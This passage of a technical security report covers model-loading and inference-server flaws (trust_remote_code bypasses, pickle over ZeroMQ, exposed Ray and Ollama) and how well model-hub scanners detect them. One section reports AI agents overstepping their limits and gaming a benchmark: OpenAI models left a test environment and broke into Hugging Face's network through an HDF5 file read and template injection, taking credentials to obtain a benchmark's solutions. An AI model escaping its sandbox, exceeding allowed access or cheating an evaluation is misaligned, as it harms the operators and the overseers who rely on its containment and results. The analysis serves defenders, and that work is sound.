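The records also differ on whether a fix exists. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026) says that no patch was publicly available at publication, and in June GitLab listed no solution for CVE-2026-46517. OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), updated in late October, lists 0.13.0 as the patched version, as does GitLab's record for CVE-2026-46432. The older statements are out of date, and users should upgrade to 0.13.0 or later.

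### A check in one function and an import in another

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, had a working check that used the user's actual `trust_remote_code` setting, but the check was in the wrong place. In *FaceHugger*, an analysis for the security company Zafran, Zaban and Shani (2026) traced three CVEs to the check's position.

A class called a pipeline connects the components of a Diffusers model. Most repositories use a pipeline that comes with the library, but an author can supply a custom one as a Python file. Loading has two stages. First, a function called download fetches the files and raises an error if the repository has a custom pipeline that the user hasn't allowed. The main loading function then reads the configuration again, selects a pipeline independently, and imports it without another check. Any difference between the data the two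 stages read can allow unapproved code to run.

| Flaw | What the check examined | What the loader imported |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | Whether the user or the configuration had named a custom pipeline | A file that matched an empty setting |
| CVE-2026-44513, pipeline from a second repository | The file list of the first repository | Code from the second repository |
| CVE-2026-44513, model on disk and pipeline from the hub | Nothing | Code from the hub |
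| CVE-2026-44513, model on disk with custom components | Nothing | Code from the model's folder |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The configuration before a change to the repository | Code added by the change |

CVE-2026-44827 came from the way Python converts values to text. If the user named no custom pipeline, that setting was `None`, which the `trust_remote_code` check correctly took to mean that no custom pipeline was in use. But the loader inserted the same value into a file name and looked for `None.py`. A repository containing that file could run code during an ordinary load, with nothing suspicious in its configuration.

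OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) covers the three variants of CVE-2026-44513. In two of them, the model was already on the user's disk, so Diffusers skipped the download function and the check inside it. This can affect careful users, who may download a repository to inspect it before loading the model. The third variant involves two repositories and requires the user to request a pipeline from the attacker's repository by name. That is a much less likely mistake than loading an ordinary model, although CVE-2026-44513 and CVE-2026-44827 have the same severity score of 8.8.

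### The race between two downloads

CVE-2026-45804 is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. The download function in Diffusers first requested the configuration file and checked it, then requested the rest of the repository. Unless the user had specified a commit, each request fetched the newest version at that moment. If someone with write access added a custom pipeline between the two requests, the check ran on the old version and the loader imported code from the new one.

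In local tests, Zaban and Shani measured a window of about 0.3 seconds between the requests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) gives about 0.5 seconds, and the actual length depends on the user's connection. Only a first or forced download is vulnerable, because Diffusers skips the second request if it already has all the files.

Suppose a repository has 10,000 first downloads a day, evenly spread, or about 0.116 per second. One change to the repository affects the downloads that started in the previous 0.3 seconds, which is about 0.035 downloads on average. With a window of 0.5 seconds, the average is about 0.058.

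If an attacker is targeting one person who downloads the model once during the day, a single change at a random moment has a 0.3 in 86,400 chance, or 1 in 288,000, of falling in the right window. But an attacker who will accept any victim can add up the chances of all 10,000 downloads. Each change would then catch about 0.035 downloads on average, so about 29 changes would catch one, and a program could make and undo that many in a day. Real downloads also cluster at busy times, which would improve the odds further.

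The attacker needs write access to a popular repository, either as its owner or through a stolen account. Anyone who starts a download while the altered version is in place gets the normal error about custom code, because the check then detects that code, so frequent changes could produce complaints. Still, Zaban and Shani are right to treat the race as a threat to a repository's users as a group, even though the risk to each user is tiny. The severity score of 7.5 reflects the difficulty of the attack and is lower than the scores for the other Diffusers flaws.

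A user who requests a specific commit avoids this problem, since both requests then return the same version. Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers that affects people who have turned trust_remote_code on. Transformers records the commit when it reads the configuration, but some of its functions don't pass it to the function that fetches the Python code, which may then download newer code than the user agreed to. Transformers prints a warning and runs the code anyway, so it fails open as PyTorch Geometric's retry does.

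Diffusers 0.38.0, released on April 30, 2026, fixed all three CVEs by moving the `trust_remote_code` check into the function that fetches every custom Python file for import, whether from the hub or the user's disk. The check no longer depends on a prediction of what the loader will do. If the repository changes during a download, the loader must still pass the check before importing the new file.

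### Why the patches missed neighbouring paths

OSV relates the vLLM flaw to two earlier ones, CVE-2025-66448 and CVE-2026-22807. The fixes for both were already in place when someone found the hard-coded values. They worked as intended but covered other routes to the same import. Transformers went through a similar sequence.

| Patch | What it covered | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-66448 | auto_map entries in the configuration loader | Other handling of auto_map at startup |
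| vLLM, CVE-2026-22807 | auto_map entries at startup more broadly | The fixed True in two model files |
| Transformers 5.3.0 | Private fields and kernels from strangers | LightGlue's inner model |
| Transformers 5.5.0 | LightGlue's inner model | Writing code to disk before asking |

The last flaw in the table is CVE-2026-80047, which CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) disclosed on September 1. Some repositories include a Python file that changes how a model generates text. Transformers downloaded this file and copied it to a folder of cached code before checking whether the user allowed it. It didn't run the file without permission, so the flaw is less serious than the others. But the file stayed on the disk after a refusal, and CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load could use it if that load uses the same folder.

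CERT/CC knew of no patch at that date and recommended clearing unexpected files from the cache. Its note lists the affected versions as 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, but its data file for the same note lists 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. Until the discrepancy is resolved, it is safer to assume that all versions from 4.49.0 to 5.16.1 are affected.

These gaps are easy to leave because trust_remote_code is an ordinary function argument. It has no effect unless each function passes it to the next and the last one checks it before importing anything. A library that supports hundreds of model designs has many such chains of calls, and contributors add more with each new model. The kernel flaw shows that a clean-up can also introduce one, when nobody thinks they are changing a security feature.

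A vulnerability report usually demonstrates one route. Maintainers can patch that route, add a test for it, and accurately announce a fix while other routes remain open. Finding those means checking every place in the code that can import a downloaded file, which takes longer than writing the patch. The vLLM advisory lists its two faulty calls by file and line, and searching the code for "trust_remote_code=True" would have found both. That search would have missed LightGlue, which read the value from a file, and the kernel loader, which never used the setting.

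Users don't report the gaps either. When a function loses a user's refusal, the model still loads and works, so the user has no reason to complain. Saltzer and Schroeder made this argument about mistakes that grant access in general. The developers in Siddiq and colleagues' study complained about the opposite error, in which a function lost their permission and the model failed to load. Developers can catch the gaps with a test that loads a harmless custom model with permission refused and fails if any of the model's code runs. They would need such a test for each route, including those that seem unrelated to custom code.

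The Diffusers fix avoids much of this work because every route now goes through one check. Transformers also has a function called get_cached_module_file that fetches custom code, but the request for permission was a separate call, and CVE-2026-80047 arose because one route made that call too late. A shared check would not have prevented the flaws in vLLM and LightGlue. In both, a value of True set by someone else had already replaced the user's refusal, so the check would have allowed the import.

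## Loaders and servers used outside the setting they were built for

The flaws in Transformers, vLLM and Diffusers were mistakes that a patch could remove. Other defaults work as their developers intended, but they rely on the network being private or the machine holding nothing of value. They become dangerous only when someone runs the software where that isn't true.

### Pickle between the processes of a server

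Large language models often don't fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so a serving engine (or inference server) such as vLLM splits the model across several and runs a separate worker process for each. A scheduler process receives users' requests and groups them into batches. The model generates text one token, or small unit of text, at a time. At every step, the scheduler has to send the workers the list of requests in the batch, the tokens to process and the locations of earlier results in GPU memory.

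The program stores this information as nested Python objects. Pickle can send them as they are, but with JSON the developers would have to update their conversion code whenever they changed a type, which happens often in a young project.

Many servers send these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version's recv_pyobj function waits for a message and passes it to pickle. Anyone who can get a message to this function can therefore run code in the server process. ZeroMQ doesn't check who sent a message unless the developers turn on its security features.

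This adds little risk when all the processes run on one computer and the socket (the endpoint where a program receives messages) accepts only local connections, because an attacker who can send it a message is usually running programs on that computer already. The address the developers give the socket determines who else can connect.

| Example of an address | Who can connect |
|---|---|
| ipc:///tmp/worker | Programs on the same computer |
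| tcp://127.0.0.1:5555 | Programs on the same computer |
| tcp://10.0.0.5:5555 | Any machine that can reach this network address |
| tcp://*:5555 | Any machine that can reach any of the computer's network addresses |

To spread a model over several computers, developers have to switch from the first two kinds of address to the last two. The asterisk is the easiest choice because it works whatever the machine's address. The rest of the program can stay the same, including the line that unpickles the messages. A firewall may still keep strangers out, but the server works equally well without one, so the operator has to know that it is necessary.

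### ShadowMQ

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how widespread this pattern had become. In 2024, researchers at Oligo, which sells software for monitoring running applications, found that Meta's Llama Stack was using recv_pyobj on sockets that accepted data from anyone who could reach them. They then found nearly the same code in four other language-model servers: vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had the flaw too.

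| Project | Date | CVE | Response, according to Oligo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | May 2025 | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on the sender |
| Max Server | June 2025 | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | Not given | None given | Incomplete fixes |
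| Sarathi-Serve | Not given | None given | Still vulnerable |

The last two entries describe the situation when Oligo published its findings, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in November 2025.

Oligo attributes the spread to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed code from both projects. The comment credits the source but doesn't mention what the original developers assumed about the network. Copied code also doesn't receive later fixes, so when vLLM's maintainers moved their users to a new engine, SGLang's developers still had to find and repair the same lines in their own project. The neighbouring routes that the trust_remote_code patches missed were within one library, whereas these copies were in other companies' software.

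Copying probably doesn't explain every case, though. The Hacker News calls the Llama flaw the root cause, but Oligo's post shows only that it was the first found. The post gives no evidence that the developers of vLLM or TensorRT-LLM took the code from Meta. They could easily have written it independently, because recv_pyobj is a ready-made function that does what they needed, and Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about such functions. Oligo adds that code-generation tools such as ChatGPT repeat common examples, vulnerable or not. If so, warning the projects that copied from one another won't stop the pattern.

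The number of servers open to attack is also hard to estimate. Oligo scanned the internet for the bytes that a ZeroMQ socket sends when a connection begins, and found thousands of exposed sockets, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. But those bytes identify only the messaging library, which has many uses outside machine learning, and a program that uses it may not use pickle. The number of vulnerable inference servers is therefore lower than the number of exposed sockets, perhaps much lower. Oligo also lists large companies that SGLang names as users, which shows that the software is popular but not that any of them left a socket open.

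The Hacker News gives two severity scores for the Llama flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The gap may reflect different assumptions about who could reach the socket. On a closed cluster, an attacker must first break into a machine, while on an exposed server a single message is enough to exploit the flaw. The code is the same in both cases, so the flaw's severity can't be judged from the code alone.

### Changing the format or checking the sender

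Meta and Modular changed the message format, so messages no longer contain instructions for pickle to execute. This protects the server even from a machine inside the cluster, provided the new decoder doesn't rebuild arbitrary objects. LangGraph's msgpack decoder did rebuild them, so replacing pickle with msgpack isn't enough by itself.

NVIDIA's developers added an HMAC check, which uses a secret key shared by all the server's processes. The sender computes a short code from the key and the message and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the codes differ. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code. As with the login tokens in MITRE's example, the receiver has to check the raw bytes before unpickling them.

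The HMAC check is a smaller change, because the processes can go on exchanging any Python object. It blocks pickles from anyone on the network who lacks the key. But every machine in the cluster has the key, so an attacker who takes over one of them can sign a malicious pickle and send it to the rest.

vLLM's fix depended on a default. An operator who took the new engine got the protection, while one who had a reason to keep the old engine would not have.

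Oligo recommends HMAC or TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, for all ZeroMQ traffic. Ordinary TLS proves only the server's identity to the client, so it stops an unknown sender only if the server also requires a certificate from the client. Oligo's simplest advice is to bind each socket to a specific network address instead of using the asterisk. This takes almost no effort and would have kept many sockets off the internet, but the protection again depends on whoever writes or configures the address.

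### Ray: a server whose purpose is to run code

Ray is a framework for distributing Python work across a cluster of computers. Users can monitor the cluster through a dashboard and submit programs, called jobs, through a programming interface. According to *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), Ray's documentation describes the dashboard as unauthenticated by design, on the explicit assumption that a firewall keeps outsiders out.

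Pickle can run code as a side effect of loading data, which developers can prevent by switching to another format. A restricted loader wouldn't help with Ray, because its users want it to run their code. Only a firewall or authentication can stop outsiders from using Ray's interface to run theirs.

In 2024 Oligo described ShadowRay, a campaign against exposed Ray clusters, as the first known to target AI workloads. The attackers exploited CVE-2023-48022, though Ray's developers dispute that it is a vulnerability. They used the clusters' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which makes a cluster valuable to such attackers even if it holds no secrets.

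An operator who relied on Ray's documentation would have known that a cluster needs a firewall. But many people start a cluster from a tutorial or a cloud provider's template, and they see no error if the firewall is missing.

### Ollama: one safe default beside an unsafe one

Ollama runs language models on a user's own computer and, by default, accepts connections only from that computer. To share it with colleagues, the user sets the OLLAMA_HOST option to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on all the computer's network addresses.

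Hammouchi and Lenzini call this the recommended way to deploy Ollama. That is a little strong, since the documentation offers it to people who want several users to share a server. The default address is fail-closed, and the owner has to change it. But Ollama also answers requests without asking for a password, and changing the address doesn't change that. An owner who follows the instructions for sharing may not realise that the default address was what made the lack of a password harmless.

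Exposure also makes ordinary bugs more serious. CVE-2024-37032, known as Probllama, was a path traversal flaw, meaning that the program accepted file paths leading outside the folder it should use. Hammouchi and Lenzini write that the all-addresses setting let attackers exploit it remotely with full administrator rights. The setting explains the remote access, but the administrator rights must have come from the account running Ollama, so the damage required the owner to misjudge that account's privileges as well as the network's exposure.

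Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues that found 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services from 15 frameworks. Many had neither authentication nor encryption. Those without authentication were concentrated on the frameworks' well-known default ports, which makes them easy to find by scanning. The total covers much more than Ollama, and some owners may have meant their services to be public. Hammouchi and Lenzini also mention a commercial scan of about one million exposed AI endpoints, but this is a broader category, so the two numbers don't show that exposure tripled.

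They conclude that so much exposure is a predictable result of the software's design, not just of carelessness. The framework's developers assume a trusted network and leave it to the operator to provide one. With hundreds of thousands of operators, some will fail to do so, and a framework that works without a password gives them no sign that anything is missing.

### What arrives at an exposed server

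Hammouchi and Lenzini, of the University of Luxembourg, also built a honeypot called InferD. A honeypot is a decoy system with no real users, so anyone who contacts it is of interest. InferD imitates 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM and several commercial interfaces. It replies with prepared text and records what the sender wanted to do. It never runs a model or any code it receives, and the operating system blocks it from opening connections to other machines.

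InferD ran on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, though nobody had advertised the server. It recorded 24,192 requests, about 430 a day, from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Most of this traffic came from people or programs checking what the server offered. Some 71% of the addresses sent a single request, and 64% of all requests either asked for the list of available models or opened the service's front page. A substantial share of the addresses belonged to known scanning services, some of which do research.

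Senders to the imitation Ollama server mostly asked for open models such as Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen, in sizes that fit on a consumer graphics card. Hammouchi and Lenzini think the senders were looking for free computing capacity. They also note that people who want large models are unlikely to look for them on Ollama, so the result partly reflects the choice of decoy.

Only 601 requests, or 2.5%, carried hidden code. They came from three addresses and all targeted the imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to models from many companies. LiteLLM can connect a model to outside tools and has a function that tests whether a tool responds. Some tools are programs on the same machine, so the function starts whatever program the request names. An administrator setting up a tool needs this, but a stranger who can reach the function can run commands on the gateway.

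These requests contained a program for stealing credentials. It would have searched the settings of running programs for about 80 names of known keys and passwords, then looked in configuration files and cloud providers' secret stores. A gateway is a good target because it holds keys for all the services it connects to. A second version with support for more cloud systems appeared three days after the first, so somebody was actively developing the program.

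The program would have returned its findings in the gateway's normal reply. An operator monitoring only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed this, because the attacker had opened the connection and the server was answering it.

Hammouchi and Lenzini call the deployment a test of their system, and one server isn't enough to measure how often real servers are attacked. InferD didn't imitate Ray or an open ZeroMQ socket, so its results don't apply to either. Hammouchi and Lenzini found no other hidden code in the stored requests, but InferD didn't save the code that people sent to its imitation of Jupyter, a notebook program for running Python. Skilled attackers are probably missing from the data, because they could ask the decoy a question with a known answer and leave when the reply was wrong. Still, the results show that strangers find an exposed server within hours, so an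 operator who plans to open a port for an afternoon and secure it later can't count on going unnoticed.

### A dataset that points to files on the reader's machine

The other assumption concerns the machine that opens a file. Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets on its own servers, for instance to convert them and make them searchable. The workers run in Kubernetes pods, which are isolated groups of containers. In July 2026, a set of OpenAI models that had left a test environment used a malicious dataset to break out of this part of the system and into Hugging Face's internal network. They were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

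Hugging Face's worker used a loader configured by a file in the dataset. The first of the attack's two parts relied on HDF5, a format for large scientific arrays that Keras also used for its older model files. An HDF5 file normally contains a description of each array, followed by the numbers. With external raw storage, the description instead gives the path of another file on the same machine, and the HDF5 library reads the numbers from there. This lets scientists with very large datasets store the description and the data separately.

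The library doesn't check whether the other file contains measurements. Any file is a series of bytes, which the library can return as an array of small numbers. A text file containing the word KEY would produce 75, 69 and 89, which anyone can turn back into letters.

When a loader on a laptop follows an HDF5 file's references to other local files, the person opening the dataset sees only files they could already open, and whoever made the dataset sees nothing. On Hugging Face's workers, the files belonged to the company, and the results went to whoever had uploaded the dataset. Heber (2026), in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, reports that the intruder uploaded valid HDF5 files, and Hugging Face's service read local files and returned their contents through its public interface.

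One of these files contained the worker's environment variables, which Linux exposes as a file. Operators often put passwords in such variables to keep them out of the source code. The intruder also obtained the worker's source code and could study how it handled datasets.

The second part of the attack used a Jinja template in the dataset's configuration, which ran the intruder's code when the worker rendered it. Malicious chat templates could do the same in llama-cpp-python. Unlike the HDF5 feature, this would have been dangerous on a laptop too. Moving the loader to a shared server made it worse, because the code ran on a machine that held the company's credentials instead of one person's.

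### Two accounts of the first step

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes the two routes as "a remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection, and says that both ran code. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the first route as a file read and says that both routes targeted the same loader.

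The later account is more reliable because Hugging Face wrote it after recovering some of the intruder's logs and matching them with records from its platform. Heber, who directs the HDF Group, which maintains the format, says that HDF5 ran no code from the attacker. The HDF Group has an interest in saying so, but his statement agrees with the later account.

Forbidding Python code shipped with the dataset would not have stopped the file read, because the HDF5 file contained no code. The harm came from a file path inside it. Most people regard HDF5 as a data format, but a file that contains such a path is not data-only. The phrase "remote-code loader" might mislead people who run similar services, because it suggests that the worker ran code shipped with the dataset.

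Hugging Face had a protection against a related attack. According to the security company Elastic, the intruder first tried to make the loader fetch credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where cloud machines can retrieve information about themselves. A list of permitted web addresses blocked these attempts. The intruder then switched to paths on the local disk, which the list didn't cover. The developers had evidently considered that a dataset might point to something it shouldn't on the network, but not on the local disk. Keras's maintainers had already dealt with a local version of this problem in their own HDF5 loader.

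### What the intruder reached

From the worker, the intruder took control of its host machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters. According to the extract on Schneier on Security, the recovered activity ran from July 9 to July 13 and included about 17,600 actions, or roughly one every 22 seconds. The intruder also got into the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code. It received the results of its commands partly through Hugging Face's own interface and partly through datasets it controlled, so here too the stolen information left by routes the service used every day.

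The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the benchmark. It also read some operational records of searches. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked published packages and container images and found them clean. The loss was small for such a deep intrusion, probably because the intruder wanted only the benchmark's solutions. Someone with the same access who wanted to alter popular models might have done far more harm, so the small loss is a poor measure of how dangerous the loader was.

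Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. The news site Forkast also reports that the company stopped its pods from reaching the metadata service and limited each of an internal connection service's credentials to one cluster. These last measures would still help if the loader had a third flaw, because an attacker who read a worker's files through any feature would find few secrets there.

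The fix for the HDF5 route changed Hugging Face's software, not the HDF5 library, so other services that open strangers' HDF5 files may have the same problem. Heber writes that external storage behaved as documented, but that "'Working as designed' does not resolve the issue". He advises such services to reject external storage unless they need it and to give the program that reads the files as little access to the disk as possible. The same applies to other HDF5 features that lead outside the file, including links to other files and plugins that the library loads while reading. The HDF Group wants to add a mode for untrusted files that refuses outside resources by default.

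| Default | Assumption | Change of surroundings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference servers unpickle any message that arrives | Only the server's own processes can connect | The socket listens on a network that others can reach | Oligo demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server |
| Ray accepts jobs without a password | A firewall surrounds the cluster | The operator provides no firewall | Attackers mined cryptocurrency on the clusters |
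| Ollama answers without a password | Only programs on the same computer can connect | The owner opens it to the network | Strangers can use the models and reach any flaw in the server |
| LiteLLM starts the program named in a connection test | The person testing is an administrator | Strangers can reach the gateway | Three addresses sent a credential thief to a decoy |
| HDF5 reads arrays from other files on the machine | The person who sees the data owns the files | A company's worker opens strangers' datasets | The intruder got the worker's secrets and source code |
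| Hugging Face's loader rendered templates in a dataset's configuration | The author of the configuration is trustworthy | Anyone can upload a dataset | The intruder ran code and reached internal clusters |

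## What model scanners report when they cannot read a file

A model hub can examine files before anyone downloads them, though it can't choose its users' loaders or remove secrets from their laptops. Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face documents scanning uploaded models. According to its documentation page *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans files each time someone changes a repository and shows the result as a badge.

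### How a scanner reaches a verdict

The Hub's scanners inspect a file without loading the model. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the scanner for pickle files lists the file's instructions with Python's disassembler, collects the name of every function the file would look up, and compares those names with lists of safe and unsafe ones. If a file refers to eval, which runs text as code, the Hub highlights the name on the file's page. Hugging Face maintains the lists on a best-effort basis and warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

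Picklescan, the tool behind this check, relies on a list of dangerous functions, so it misses any that nobody thought to include, a weakness Saltzer and Schroeder described. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two malicious PyTorch models that the security company ReversingLabs found on the Hub and Picklescan had not flagged. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, instead flags everything outside a list of trusted libraries.

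Hugging Face also uses scanners from other companies. Protect AI's Guardian matches files against definitions of threats, most of them specific to one framework or format. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner looks for code in the file and tries to judge whether it is malicious, which is meant to reduce false alarms. ClamAV is a general antivirus program.

The final label is the most severe one that any scanner returns. This rule is sensible when one scanner misses something that another catches, but it fails open when no scanner supports the file's format. A scanner that can't read a file has nothing severe to report, so the file gets the label "Safe", just as it would if every scanner had examined it thoroughly and found nothing.

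### The test on Hugging Face

Digregorio and colleagues asked Hugging Face for permission and then uploaded 11 files. Six exploited the flaws they had found in Keras and skops, and each opened a command shell on the machine that loaded it. The researchers had not tried to hide anything in the files, and the CVEs had been public for several weeks. The other five were Keras models for comparison: one with a malicious Lambda layer, two with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and two without one.

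Picklescan labelled all 11 files "not a pickle" and ClamAV found no issue in any of them, so the table shows only the other two scanners' results and the final label.

| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious .keras, function named as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Malicious .keras, safe mode turned off from inside | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
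| Malicious Lambda layer, HDF5 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, .keras | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two malicious .skops archives | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Malicious pickle with a .skops name | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, both formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, both formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Four of the seven malicious files were labeled "Unsafe", two were labeled "Safe", and one received no label. Uploading the unlabeled file again produced the same result. Two of the four harmless files were also labeled "Unsafe".

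The two skops archives are the clearest failure. Protect AI had no threat definitions for skops, yet its scanner returned "No issue", the same result it gave for the harmless Keras models without a Lambda layer. JFrog's "not a model" was wrong, but it at least indicated that its scanner had not recognised the file. The final label left that result out. Skops was not an obscure format, since Hugging Face itself introduced it in 2022 as a secure way to share scikit-learn models.

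Picklescan's result for the one real pickle file had a simpler cause. The tool determined the file's format from its name instead of its contents, so it never checked for dangerous functions.

The false alarms came from treating every use of a feature as a threat. Protect AI's definition was based on the presence of a Lambda layer, regardless of what the layer did. Protect AI has described commercial scanners that can reconstruct a Lambda layer's code and determine what it would run, but the results on the Hub didn't reflect that ability. Its scanner called the harmless layers suspicious and found no issue with the malicious one in the .keras file. JFrog's scanner was right about both malicious Lambda layers, but it also reported malicious code in the harmless ones. A user who sees enough false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

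Protect AI's scanner precisely identified the attack in only one of the Keras files, the one that named a function as a layer. It could do so because the company had learned of the flaw, CVE-2025-1550, through its own bug bounty programme and written a rule for it. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* says that the scanner was warning Hub users before the public disclosure. Digregorio and colleagues write that the new rule came after the disclosure, perhaps because Hugging Face announced it only afterwards. JFrog's scanner still missed the file weeks after the details were public.

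Eleven files are too few to estimate a detection rate for the Hub, but the test shows that the "Safe" label can appear on a file that none of the scanners supports.

### Changes since the test

Hugging Face has added more scanning. In August 2025, at about the time of the test, Cisco announced that ClamAV, which it develops, could now detect dangerous deserialisation in common model formats such as .pt and .pkl. Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning still says that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits. Cisco's statement is more likely to be current, because the page also still describes safetensors as a new format that Hugging Face is experimenting with.

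In October 2025 VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs, began showing its results on the Hub. VirusTotal was also adding support for specialised tools, including Picklescan and Protect AI's open-source ModelScan. According to Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, ModelScan reads HDF5, pickle and SavedModel files. It lists the files it skipped only if the user sets a separate option.

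These additions improve coverage of pickle, the format the Hub already covered best. None of the announcements mentions skops or a new label for unsupported files. Digregorio and colleagues have not published a repeat of the test, so the two archives might get a different label today, but there is no evidence that they would.

According to Hugging Face's documentation, a missing badge can mean that a file is queued, that it is being scanned, or that its scan ended in an error. Showing no badge is better than labeling the file "Safe", but users can't tell a short delay from a permanent failure. The repository displays a warning only if a scanner has found at least one file unsafe, so a repository full of unread files displays no warning.

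Badges and warnings also work only if someone looks at the website, and a user who loads a model with one line of code may never open the page. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the Hub's warning as a little tag next to the file.

Malicious repositories still get past the scanners. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 JFrog found one that contained no weights and drew no warning from the Hub. Hugging Face disabled it the same day, and JFrog knew of no victims.

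### What the counts measure

By April 1, 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It had flagged 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, or nearly seven per model. If each flagged model had its own repository, about one in 27 repositories contained something suspicious.

That total is the number of models that use features an attacker could also use, not an estimate of how many are malicious. Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", reasonably, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The total therefore includes both models that use a Lambda layer to rescale images and models built to steal data.

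JFrog claims that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives that the Hub's other scanners produce. The figure doesn't show how many of their warnings were false. JFrog sells a competing product, and in the test its scanner gave the harmless Lambda layers a more severe label than Protect AI's did.

The count of scanned versions is even weaker evidence of protection. Protect AI's scanner had no rules for the skops archives but still returned an ordinary result for them, so the 4.47 million scanned versions may include other files it could not assess. The counts also can't include the malicious files it missed.

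Two later searches counted models that someone had identified as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues found 23 among 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files, about one in 3,400. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on November 26, 2026, which found five malicious GGUF models still online. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. The number of victims is unknown, since one person can download a file repeatedly or never use it. Düzgün looked for threats in only one format, so the count excludes malicious models in other formats. Still, both searches suggest that malicious models are far rarer than Protect AI's warnings.

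### Running the model and watching what it does

The 23 models came from RE-MOAT, a different kind of scanner that runs a model and observes its effects on the computer. Digregorio and colleagues built it as a version of MOAT, a method they proposed in a June 2026 paper.

A program must make a system call to the operating system to open a file, contact another machine or start a second program. RE-MOAT intercepts each call and translates it into an action, such as reading a particular file. It then checks the action against a list of those expected from that framework, with separate lists for loading a model and making predictions. For example, PyTorch is expected to read model.pt while loading it, but not the system's list of user accounts. RE-MOAT logs any action outside the list, whatever the model's format.

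This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's rule to behaviour. For most software it would cause constant false alarms, because legitimate programs do so many different things, but models are more uniform. One PyTorch model may recognise birds and another may translate Dutch, but the framework loads both in nearly the same way. To write the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from the Hub, and checked each new kind of action by hand. The five lists have between 4 and 21 entries each, and cover loading and prediction in PyTorch and Keras, and prediction in TensorFlow.

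The researchers tested RE-MOAT with the frameworks' own protections switched off. It detected all 31 demonstration attacks, including ones based on eight CVEs for which it had no specific rules. Four of the attacks exploited a flaw, not public at the time, in the Keras layer that loads external SavedModels. The researchers had noticed the flaw because RE-MOAT reported that harmless models containing that layer opened other files.

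RE-MOAT raised 23 alarms on the files from the Hub, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 models were malicious. There were therefore no false alarms, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody inspected the other 77,951 files by hand. The researchers also ran only the loading phase, so a model that attacked when making its first prediction would have passed.

They then compared RE-MOAT with other tools on 334 of the pickle models used to test PickleBall, the loader with a separate policy for each library. They first relabelled 21 of the 80 malicious models as harmless. Eighteen of these only printed a message, and the other three failed to run anything harmful. The choice of labels changes the results considerably.

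| Tool | False alarms, new labels | Missed, new labels | False alarms, earlier labels | Missed, earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12.7% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| ModelTracer | 0.4% | 28.8% | 0.4% | 47.5% |
| Fickling | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| PickleBall | 26.5% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% |

ModelTracer also runs the model but looks for a short list of suspicious calls, which may explain why it misses so many. For PyTorch's restricted loader and PickleBall, a false alarm means a harmless model didn't load.

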